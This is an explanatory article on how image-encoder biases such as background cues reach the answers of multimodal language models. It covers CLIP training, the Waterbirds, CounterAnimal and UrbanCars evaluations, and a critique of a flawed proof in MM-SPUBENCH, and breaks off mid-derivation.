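# Spurious correlations in multimodal large language models: how biases of the image encoder reach the model's answers

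## How a multimodal model reads an image, and what makes a correlation spurious

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use MLLMs to describe photographs, to read charts and documents, and to answer questions about images, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Most MLLMs process the image with a second network, the image encoder, which developers have usually already trained on captioned pictures from the web. In those pictures, fire hydrants appear on streets and microwaves appear in kitchens, so an encoder can learn to recognise an object partly by its surroundings. An MLLM built on such an encoder may then miss a hydrant in a living room, or report a hydrant on a street that has none. The second error, reporting an object that is not in the image, is called object hallucination.

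### From pixels to an answer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a hydrant on a pavement and asks what the red object by the kerb is. LLaVA, an open research model from 2023, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 have about the simplest design that can answer such a question. Researchers were still experimenting on LLaVA-1.5 in 2026.

The software first pads the photograph to a square, scales it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, the number given in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). The hydrant may fill thirty or forty of them, and road, parked cars and house fronts fill the rest.

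The image encoder is a vision transformer, a type of layered network. It turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers, and each layer adds information from all the other patches to that vector. By the last layer, the vector at the hydrant's position also carries information about the street. The encoder needs this mixing because a patch of plain red paint could belong to many different objects. But the mixing also means that deleting the street patches' vectors from the encoder's output may not remove the street's influence.

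Next comes the connector, the layers that convert the encoder's vectors into inputs the language model can read. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the step as

H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

where X is the image, g the encoder, Z the encoder's vectors and W the matrix. The result H has one vector per patch, each as long as the vectors that the language model uses for words. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, and *OnceSelect* (2026) gives its dimensions: 1,024 numbers in, 4,096 out. This connector handles each patch's vector separately and has no access to the photograph. It can re-express what the encoder passed on, but it cannot restore a detail that the encoder lost.

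The 576 converted vectors then join the words of the question in the language model's input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a later model family, where the patch vectors sit in the context like the vectors of any other token (a word or piece of a word). The language model produces its answer one token at a time ("a", "fire", "hydrant"). Each step depends on the image vectors, the question, and what the language model learned from text, including that hydrants stand by kerbs. So the street in the image can influence the answer through the encoder, and the language model's knowledge of which words usually appear with "hydrant" can influence it independently of the encoder.

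### Who trains what, and when

LLaVA's developers started from two finished networks, an image encoder from the CLIP family and a language model named Vicuna. In the first stage they froze both, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the matrix W so that the language model would reproduce the captions of 595,000 images. In the second stage they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written those examples from the images' captions and object coordinates. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so only W and the language model could compensate for any confusions it had learned.

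Later developers have mostly kept the three parts but freeze them less during training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that starts from SigLIP 2, a newer family that also learns from images paired with text, and a connector that merges each block of two by two patches into one token. The connector trains alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts train together on roughly two trillion more. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes an encoder that was never frozen, so that it could learn from Korean material. An unfrozen encoder can in principle unlearn a dependence on streets, but the dependence can also grow stronger if the new pictures show the same streets.

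Some models go further and train vision and language together from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reserves the term "native" for a single model that learns from scratch on mixed images and text, with no later step to align two finished parts. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still places most vision-language models in the older category, which aligns separately trained parts. In practice, the label "native" is used more loosely. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents a native model that mixes images into some 15 trillion tokens of joint training, yet its encoder starts from SigLIP weights and first trains separately on a trillion tokens. Its successor *Kimi K3* (2026), with 2.8 trillion parameters, seems to fit the definition better. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the K3 encoder learned from scratch by next-token prediction, the usual training task for language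 models. Youtu-VL 2.0 itself uses a ready-made encoder. Training from scratch avoids inheriting biases from CLIP or SigLIP, but it doesn't remove spurious correlations from the new training data, such as hydrants appearing mostly on streets.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP-type encoders remain the usual choice. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoder and language model, and the top nine all use SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the original method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text.

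Each encoder boils its input down to a single vector. Training takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption, which makes N × N combinations, of which N are real pairs. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Training raises it for the real pairs and lowers it for the rest. Write s(i, j) for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, divided by a temperature τ that training also adjusts. Then

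image loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) )

caption loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(j, i) )

and the full contrastive loss is the average of the two. The fraction in the first line is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second line does the same in reverse, picking the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so pure guessing gives a loss of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,768), and perfect matching gives zero.

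They first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because it learned too slowly. The contrastive task is easier because the model only has to match each caption to its image. Nothing in the loss ties the word "hydrant" to the hydrant's own pixels, so any feature that helps the model pick the right caption lowers the loss, including the street.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a fire hydrant." and "A photo of a parking meter.", and computes a vector for each. The model picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. For example, imagine that the similarities are 0.27 for the hydrant, 0.24 for the parking meter and 0.20 for a postbox. Multiplying them by 100, the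 largest factor that Radford and colleagues allowed, and converting the results to probabilities gives the hydrant about 95 per cent and the parking meter just under 5. If a living-room background lowered the hydrant's similarity by 0.04 and didn't affect the others, the model would pick the parking meter.

This method reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. An MLLM, however, does not use the final similarity scores. LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and these may well hold details that the single summary vector loses. A wrong zero-shot answer from CLIP is therefore a reason to suspect a similar error in the MLLM built on it, but not proof of one.

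### Core features, spurious cues and the use of them

*MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) introduces a set of test questions about spurious biases in MLLMs and divides the content of an input into three kinds of feature. A core feature, such as the shape of the hydrant, makes an answer correct. A spurious feature, or spurious cue, such as the street, often accompanies the correct answer but doesn't make it correct. A noise feature is particular to one image, such as a pigeon that happened to fly past.

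Which part of an image is the core feature and which is the cue depends on the question. If the user asks where someone took the photograph, the street is the core feature and the hydrant becomes the cue.

A spurious correlation is the statistical link in the data between a spurious cue and an answer. If 95 of every 100 hydrant photographs show a street, against 30 of every 100 photographs in general, the data contain one. *MM-SPUBENCH* expresses the idea with conditional probabilities:

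p(z | c, core) ≫ p(z | core)

Here z is the cue, c is the answer, and ≫ means "much greater than". Taken literally, the formula can't hold if the core feature fully determines the answer, because adding the answer to the condition then adds no information and the two sides are equal. It works better as shorthand for the looser idea that the cue and label occur together far more often than the nature of the object requires.

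Spurious bias is a model's tendency to use a spurious correlation when it answers. We can measure the correlation from the data alone, but we can detect the bias only from the model's behaviour, for instance by changing the street while keeping the hydrant the same. A model trained on heavily skewed pictures may still recognise hydrants by their shape. Finding traces of the street in the encoder's vectors doesn't establish bias either, because a good encoder should record the street for use in answering other questions.

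Using the street as a cue is reasonable when the hydrant is only a red smudge in the distance. Relying on the surroundings becomes a problem when the object is in plain view and the model still answers from them instead.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The classic test for this kind of bias, the Waterbirds dataset, predates MLLMs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other birds are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land.

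Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The following numbers are invented, for a classifier tested on 1,000 images with the same 95-to-5 split:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 282 of 285 correct (98.9%) | 6 of 15 correct (40.0%) |
| Landbird | 21 of 35 correct (60.0%) | 658 of 665 correct (98.9%) |

The classifier gets 967 images right, an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent, which looks excellent. But a program that ignored the bird and went by the background alone would score 95 per cent on the same images. The average can hardly tell the two apart. Worst-group accuracy can: it is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst,

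worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups of (correct answers in the group / images in the group)

and comes to 40 per cent for the classifier and zero for the background program. It also stays put when the mix of images changes. With equal numbers in all four groups, and the same accuracy in each, the classifier's average would fall to about 74 per cent and its worst-group accuracy would still be 40.

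Real results are similar. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in the standard way. Its test accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average but 60.0 per cent on the worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. If that was the group at 60 per cent, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point. The classifier labelled every training image correctly, including those 56, so it had fitted those images without learning from them what a waterbird looks like on land.

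Their other experiments show that a network's reliance on a correlation can change while the correlation in the data stays the same. They trained the same kind of network on the same images, but minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and stopped after one pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0 per cent, while average accuracy fell to 93.2 per cent.

Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. Someone must identify the cue in advance, because the cue defines the groups. The measure is also unstable when groups are small. In the invented table, one more correct waterbird on land would raise it by almost seven points. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues divided each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, then reweighted the average accuracy to match the training mix. A low score for one group also does not prove that the background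 caused the errors, because some birds are harder to recognise. Comparing backgrounds within a class gives stronger evidence. In the table, accuracy is 98.9 per cent for waterbirds on water and 40 per cent for waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy can mislead for CLIP-type models too. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of them on ImageNet and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, cars are pasted into scenes that contain two cues, the background and a second object such as a cow or a traffic light. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1 and 83.0 per cent had worst-group accuracies of 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars.

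Researchers still use Waterbirds regularly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results for the original dataset and for a version with corrected labels. Results need to be interpreted differently, though, when researchers show the pictures to an MLLM and ask about them in words. The ResNet-50 learned to associate birds with backgrounds from the 95-to-5 split, whereas an MLLM that has never trained on Waterbirds can only have learned such associations from its own training data, where nobody controlled how often gulls appeared over water.

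## How image encoders come to depend on spurious cues

### Why grass helps to find the cow's caption

CLIP training rewards an encoder for matching each image in a batch to its own caption, and the encoder can get better at this without recognising the object. Take a batch of four photographs: a cow in a meadow, a sailing boat, a microwave and a fire hydrant. Each has a short caption that names only the object. Before training, the cow photograph is equally similar to all four captions, so the right one gets a probability of 1/4 and the image loss for this photograph is −log(1/4), or 1.39. Suppose the encoder then learns to detect grass, and this raises the scaled similarity between the photograph and "a cow" by 3. The probability rises to e³ / (e³ + 3) = 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14, although the encoder has learned nothing about cows.

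Detecting grass is less useful if a sheep in a meadow replaces the boat, because grass then also raises the similarity with "a sheep". The table gives the loss for the cow photograph in both batches, assuming that detecting the cow also adds 3 to the similarity with the right caption.

| What the encoder detects | Loss, batch with the boat | Loss, batch with the sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 1.39 |
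| Grass only | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Cow only | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Grass and cow | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Learning to recognise the cow lowers the loss of an encoder that already detects grass by only 0.13 in the batch with the boat, but by 0.69 in the batch with the sheep. Even in the sheep batch, detecting grass still lowers the loss of an encoder that can recognise the cow from 0.14 to 0.05, because grass helps to rule out the microwave and the hydrant.

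CLIP's real batches are more like the one with the sheep. If one photograph in a hundred shows grass, using the grass narrows 32,768 captions to about 328 and lowers the loss from 10.4 to 5.8. Only other features, such as the animal's shape, can lower it further. Training therefore pushes the encoder to use both the cue and the core feature, and the outcome depends on how much weight it gives each.

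Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, work out those weights for a simplified case, in which each encoder is a single matrix and the loss has no logarithm. The similarity of an image and a text is then approximately

similarity ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image, bⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text, and Cᵢⱼ is their covariance in the training data, a measure of how strongly they vary together. If cows mostly stand on grass, the entry that links grass in the image to "cow" in the text is positive, even if no caption mentions grass.

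For example, suppose the animal is a cow (+1) or a camel (−1), the ground is grass (+1) or sand (−1), and 95 per cent of photographs show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The covariance between animal and ground is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the animals also vary in appearance with a variance of 1, and the captions describe that variation, the entry linking the animal in the image to the animal in the text is 1 + 1 = 2. A typical cow on sand scores 2 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which is positive, so the model correctly answers "cow". If a fence half hides the same cow and reduces the strength of the animal feature to 0.3, the score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.3, and the model answers "camel".

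If the captions gave only the animal's name, the 2 would fall to 1, and the ground would count for almost as much as the cow. Xue and colleagues therefore conclude that contrastive training resists spurious cues better than training on class labels, provided the captions are detailed.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from almost the same model. They assume that the background gives a stronger signal than the animal because it fills a large part of the image (at least 1.5 times as strong when the variance is 1), and that animal and background almost always match. Under these assumptions, they prove that CLIP gets at least about half of the images wrong when the background contradicts the animal. In the example, a background of strength 1.5 contributes 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.03, just enough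 to outweigh even a typical cow. The two papers thus differ mainly over how strong a background is compared with an object, which a proof cannot establish for real photographs.

Experiments with real networks support the basic mechanism. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, overlaid a number on each training image and added the same number to its captions. A small model trained from scratch then matched images to captions perfectly when the test pairs had numbers, and scored zero when they didn't. CLIP, which they only fine-tuned, scored lower without the numbers than it had before fine-tuning. Its performance did not suffer when the numbers could not help with matching, either because they appeared only on the images or because every pair had the same one. A number unique to each image is a far better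 cue than grass, but Bleeker and colleagues also tested numbers shared by several pairs, and found that the models relied on a number more when fewer pairs shared it.

The strength of the correlation between cue and subject in the training data also matters. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that a camera and its settings leave in the pixels. These traces correlate with the subject of the image. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They trained encoders with the CLIP loss on three sets of 6.4 million web images, in which the link between subject and camera data was weaker than usual, normal or stronger. When the task was to find images of the same subject, the camera traces consistently interfered most with the encoders trained on the strongest link. These encoders were also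 the worst at recognising objects in general.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, looked for the same effect in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million web images with captions. For pairs of words in the captions they computed the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

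which is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they occur together more often. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second thing. The PMI of the pair correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.97, and accuracy was 14 points lower for the least associated 5 per cent of pairs than for the most associated. Generated pictures of odd combinations may simply be worse pictures. But pasting a small image of an unrelated thing onto real photographs also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points.

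### CounterAnimal

CLIP's reputation for robustness had rested largely on its results on variants of ImageNet, which researchers had designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test for the cues that CLIP had picked up from its own training data.

They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each of a range of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife. They removed the unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, whose image encoder was ViT-B/32, a "base"-size vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy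 background in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

Polar bears are a typical case. The model used for selection recognised 97.6 per cent of them on snow but 70.9 per cent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8 per cent against the sky to 41.8 per cent in trees. Across all animals, it fell from 67.1 to 37.0 per cent.

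Other CLIP models did better but still lost accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, fell from 86.4 to 73.1 per cent. Larger models generally had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, accuracy fell by 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the largest, ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind did not reliably help, but stricter data selection did. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, lost 9.4 points, while the same network trained on LAION-2B lost 16.0.

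Surprisingly, models trained on ImageNet's labels lost fewer points than CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 trained on those labels lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost between 14.4 and 20.9.

### Did the choice of photographs decide the comparison?

Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did poorly, then found that CLIP models lost more accuracy on them than other models did. When they repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the other models lost more accuracy than the CLIP models. The table gives the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points.

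| Model | Backgrounds chosen with CLIP | Backgrounds chosen with the ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CLIP (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP (LAION-2B) | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP (OpenAI) | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 15.4 | 27.7 |

Each kind of model did worse than the other when it was the one used for the selection. So CounterAnimal is not evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than ImageNet classifiers do. The two kinds of model seem to have learned different cues from different data. Wang and colleagues also draw that conclusion, and their other experiments are consistent with it. They trained models on coloured digits whose shape and colour each predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, and then reversed the colours. Accuracy was 50.1 per cent with either contrastive or ordinary supervised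 training.

Selection also inflates the drops. When a model's results are used to pick the best and worst background for each animal, that model must show a drop, and part of it will be luck. For instance, the selecting model lost 17.5 points on beavers between water and grass, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data did 9.3 points better on grass.

Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same project, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the top results. By their counts, the easy background was more common for 36 of 44 animals, so the backgrounds aren't arbitrary. For example, polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once.

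Even when every photograph is real, a drop in accuracy can have causes other than the background. For example, a flamingo in the sky has a different pose from one standing in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested this with a method that groups similar patches, hides one group at a time from a CLIP ViT-B/16 and measures how far the similarity with the predicted class falls. The model got 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones wrong. The background drove only 6.2 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3 per cent on hard ones. These errors make up about 2.0 per cent of all easy photographs and 3.4 per cent of all hard ones, so they would explain less than a tenth of the difference in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

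This probably understates the role of the background, because the method assigns each error to the region that matters most, and a background can change a close decision between jaguar and cheetah without being the main influence. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into twenty different settings, average accuracy fell by 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the class. The generator may also have altered the objects, so the average drop could overstate the effect of the background.

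*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses a method, OCCAM, that masks out the background before CLIP classifies the object. Masking hardly changed the gap between easy and hard photographs for two strong models, which was about 10 points for the one trained on DataComp and about 6 for the one trained on another filtered collection. Something other than the background must account for much of the remaining gap in those models.

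### Does a larger encoder help?

CounterAnimal suggested that larger CLIP models depend less on spurious cues. *From What to How* (2025) supports this, finding that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only things that usually appear with it. However, Qu and Xie found little change with size. Their 14.8-point gap between common and rare pairs shrank to 13.4 points in the largest of four models.

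Sarridis and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides ImageNet and UrbanCars, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task in CelebA is to classify people as blond or not blond. The spurious cue is gender, because few of the men are blond, and accuracy is usually lowest for blond men. In UrbanCars, the model must distinguish city cars (compacts, sports cars, sedans) from country cars (trucks, jeeps, pickups). The two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object make eight groups.

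Sarridis and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the models' size and their performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the larger model always does better, and 0 would mean that larger models tend to do neither better nor worse.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
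| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

On UrbanCars, model size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy (0.05). Using 80 different prompt templates raised the correlation to 0.19, which was still lower than on ImageNet. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 for images where both the background and the accompanying object suited the car, but only 0.16 where both contradicted it. Larger models seem to have improved mainly on images where context helps.

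Correlations across such a mixed collection can be misleading, because larger models often also use newer data and smaller patches. So Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models, from 11 groups, that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher than the smaller one on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

The evidence for the 4.2-point average loss on UrbanCars is much weaker than the evidence for the gain on ImageNet. The larger model scored higher in 25 of 26 comparisons on ImageNet. On UrbanCars it scored higher in 12, lower in 13 and the same in one, with changes ranging from −48 to +35 points. These changes have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so an average of −4.2 would be indistinguishable from zero even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, because many share a model.

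The loss is also concentrated in the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, whose nine comparisons average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. In all five SigLIP groups, going from the "base" to the "large" network lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10 and 48 points. The data therefore support the claim that larger networks don't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, but not that they lower it, except perhaps from base to large in the SigLIP families.

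The two tests also may not measure only reliance on spurious cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour for which CelebA is known, so a low score on CelebA may have other causes. When researchers use UrbanCars without training, a model that tends to answer "country car" in every setting will do badly on city cars, so its worst-group accuracy will be low even if it ignores the background. This tendency could produce swings of 40 points between sister models.

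### Training data, patches and resolution

In the 194-model study, the evidence for an effect of data size is stronger than for model size, but Sarridis and colleagues attach even more importance to curation, the selection of good image-caption pairs. Their main evidence is that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, average 78.7 per cent worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered, average 54.1 per cent. They attribute this 25-point gap to "curation alone".

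Their own figures make that hard to accept. DFN-2B, a curated collection related to DFNDR-2B, averages only 62.8 per cent. DFNDR-2B is also "reinforced" with synthetic captions and with the outputs of stronger models for the new model to imitate. Its makers developed it for MobileCLIP2, a family of compact models that averages 80.1 per cent, so the effects of the data and the model family are difficult to separate. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated but averages 49.7 per cent, less than the supposedly unfiltered collection. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is not, both average 62.0 per cent, although the models trained on DataComp-1B are 23 points better on ImageNet.

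The comparison also changes when the network is held constant. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scores 70.8 per cent, while one trained on the filtered DataComp-1B scores 61.2. The low average for CommonCrawl-2.5B comes largely from a few bigger models, one of which scores 26.8.

CommonCrawl-2.5B may itself be filtered. The models come from OpenCLIP, a public library of CLIP-type models, and *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) lists the library's checkpoint "metaclip_fullcc" under the name MetaCLIP. MetaCLIP curates web data by balancing the topics of the captions. If Sarridis and colleagues used "metaclip_fullcc", as seems likely, the 25-point gap is between two curated collections.

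Curation may still help. On CounterAnimal, training the same network on filtered data was associated with smaller accuracy drops. But most filters aren't designed to reduce spurious correlations. LAION-400M and DataComp, for example, keep the image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scores highly. If that model gives a cow on a beach a low score because of the beach, the filter will tend to remove the photographs that would help the next model learn to ignore the background.

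Patch size has a steadier effect. In seven pairs of models that differ only in patch size, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars six times, by 6.8 points on average. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. Results on CounterAnimal are consistent with those on UrbanCars: OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost 16.5 points on the hard photographs and its ViT-B/32 lost 23.5. This may be because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 small patches but only 49 large ones, and a large patch is more likely to contain both car and street. This would matter less in a portrait, where the hair fills much of the picture.

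Higher resolution also increases the number of patches. Over 25 matched comparisons, raising the resolution improved worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 3.4 points on average and barely changed it on CelebA. The gains were irregular, with accuracy rising 9.8 points from 256 to 384 pixels but falling 8 points from 224 to 240.

### The encoders that MLLMs use

Of the 16 families in the study, three matter most for MLLMs: the original CLIP (used in LLaVA), SigLIP (Kimi K2.5) and SigLIP 2 (Qwen3-VL). Qu and Xie name Molmo as another open model built on a CLIP encoder. Instead of choosing among all captions, a model trained with SigLIP's loss makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each image and caption. Grass is still a useful cue, because the model can use it to reject most of the wrong captions.

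On UrbanCars, the average worst-group accuracy is 53.3 per cent for CLIP, 67.9 for SigLIP and 60.1 for SigLIP 2, but accuracy varies more within each family than between families. For example, three of the encoders have the same nominal size, SO400M. The SigLIP version with 14-pixel patches and 384-pixel images scores 86.4 per cent, the best of any model that Sarridis and colleagues recommend. The SigLIP 2 version with 16-pixel patches scores 48.8 per cent at the same resolution and 64.0 at 512 pixels. On ImageNet, both SigLIP 2 encoders score about one point higher than the SigLIP encoder.

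These scores come from zero-shot classification and do not carry over directly to an MLLM, though probing the encoders inside MLLMs can test part of what carries over. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on CounterAnimal by scoring the likelihood of twenty possible names for the main object. Its accuracy fell from 40.1 per cent on the easy photographs to 30.1 on the hard ones. The accuracy of its encoder, used as an ordinary CLIP classifier with the same twenty names, fell from 87.6 per cent to 75.2. LLaVA-1.5 lost slightly fewer percentage points than its encoder but a larger share of its accuracy, about a quarter compared with a seventh.

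## The argument that encoder bias spreads into image-text alignment

LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder both lost accuracy on the hard CounterAnimal photographs, but they may have failed for separate reasons. *MM-SPUBENCH* offers a mathematical argument that the encoder's bias passes into the rest of the model. According to the paper, if the training images contain a strong spurious correlation, the image-text alignment (the learned correspondence between image content and words) will contain one too, even if the correlation is weak in the text. The abstract of the first version, an oral presentation at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, describes biases that "cascade" from the vision model into the alignment. The proof contains an error, and its conclusion does not follow from its premises.

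### The definition and the proposition

Suppose a user photographs a boot on a bathroom floor and asks an MLLM what the object is. If the soap dispensers in the training images mostly stood in bathrooms, the room may push the model towards "soap dispenser". Call the bathroom z and the answer "soap dispenser" c. The core features come in two parts: x for those in the image, such as the dispenser's outline, and y for those in the text, such as the words that describe it. Definition 3.1 of *MM-SPUBENCH*, in its multimodal form, requires

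p(z | x, y, c) ≫ p(z | x, y)

Among the training pairs that have the core features x and y, bathrooms must be much more common in those whose answer is "soap dispenser" than overall.

The inequality adapts one from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a study of how classifiers fail on rare groups. They use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of an answer into three factors:

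p(c | x, z) = [p(x | c) / p(x)] × [p(z | c, x) / p(z | x)] × p(c)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the evidence from the cue, and the third is how common the answer is. Suppose the outline alone makes "soap dispenser" 10 per cent likely, and 77 per cent of dispensers with that outline stand in bathrooms, compared with 20 per cent of all objects with that outline. Seeing the bathroom then multiplies the probability by 0.77/0.20, which raises it to about 39 per cent. Yang and colleagues call a correlation spurious when the second factor is far above 1 in the training data but equal to 1 in the test data.

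Proposition 3.1 has two premises:

images: p(z | x, c) ≫ p(z | x)

text: p(z | y, c) ≈ p(z | y)

The appendix puts the first under the heading "In Vision Encoder" and the second under "In LLM", although both describe training data. According to the proposition, the inequality in Definition 3.1 therefore holds for image and text together.

### The derivation

The appendix first works out the left side of the inequality:

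p(z | x, y, c) = p(x, y | z, c) p(z | c) / p(x, y | c)

= p(x | z, c) p(y | z, c) p(z | c) / [p(x | c) p(y | c)]

= p(z | x, c) p(z | y, c) p(z | c) / [p(z | c) p(z | c)]

= p(z | x, c) p(z | y, c) / p(z)

The first line is Bayes' theorem. The second assumes that the image features and text features are independent, both among dispensers in bathrooms and among dispensers in general. The third applies Bayes' theorem to each feature separately. In the fourth, cancelling one p(z | c) should leave p(z | c) in the denominator, but the appendix has p(z). The two are equal only if bathrooms are as common in pictures of dispensers as in pictures generally, meaning that the cue and the answer are uncorrelated.

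The right side goes similarly, without c:

p(z | x, y) = p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z) / p(x, y)

= [p(z | x) p(z | y) / p(z)] × [p(x) p(y) / p(x, y)]

≈ p(z | x) p(z | y) / p(z)

The last step sets the second bracket to 1, which assumes that images and their captions are independent. If one photograph in a thousand shows a boot, and both the outline and the caption always identify it, then p(x) p(y) is one in a million, p(x, y) is one in a thousand, and the bracket is 0.001.

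Independence is more reasonable in the model of Xue and colleagues, where a single vector, representing something like "a cow on grass", generates both the image and the caption, each with its own noise. Once we know the whole vector, the caption adds little information about the image. But in *MM-SPUBENCH*, z is only the cue. If we know only that there is grass, there may or may not be a cow, and the cow still links the image to its caption.

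To finish, the appendix multiplies the two premises together,

p(z | x, c) p(z | y, c) ≫ p(z | x) p(z | y)

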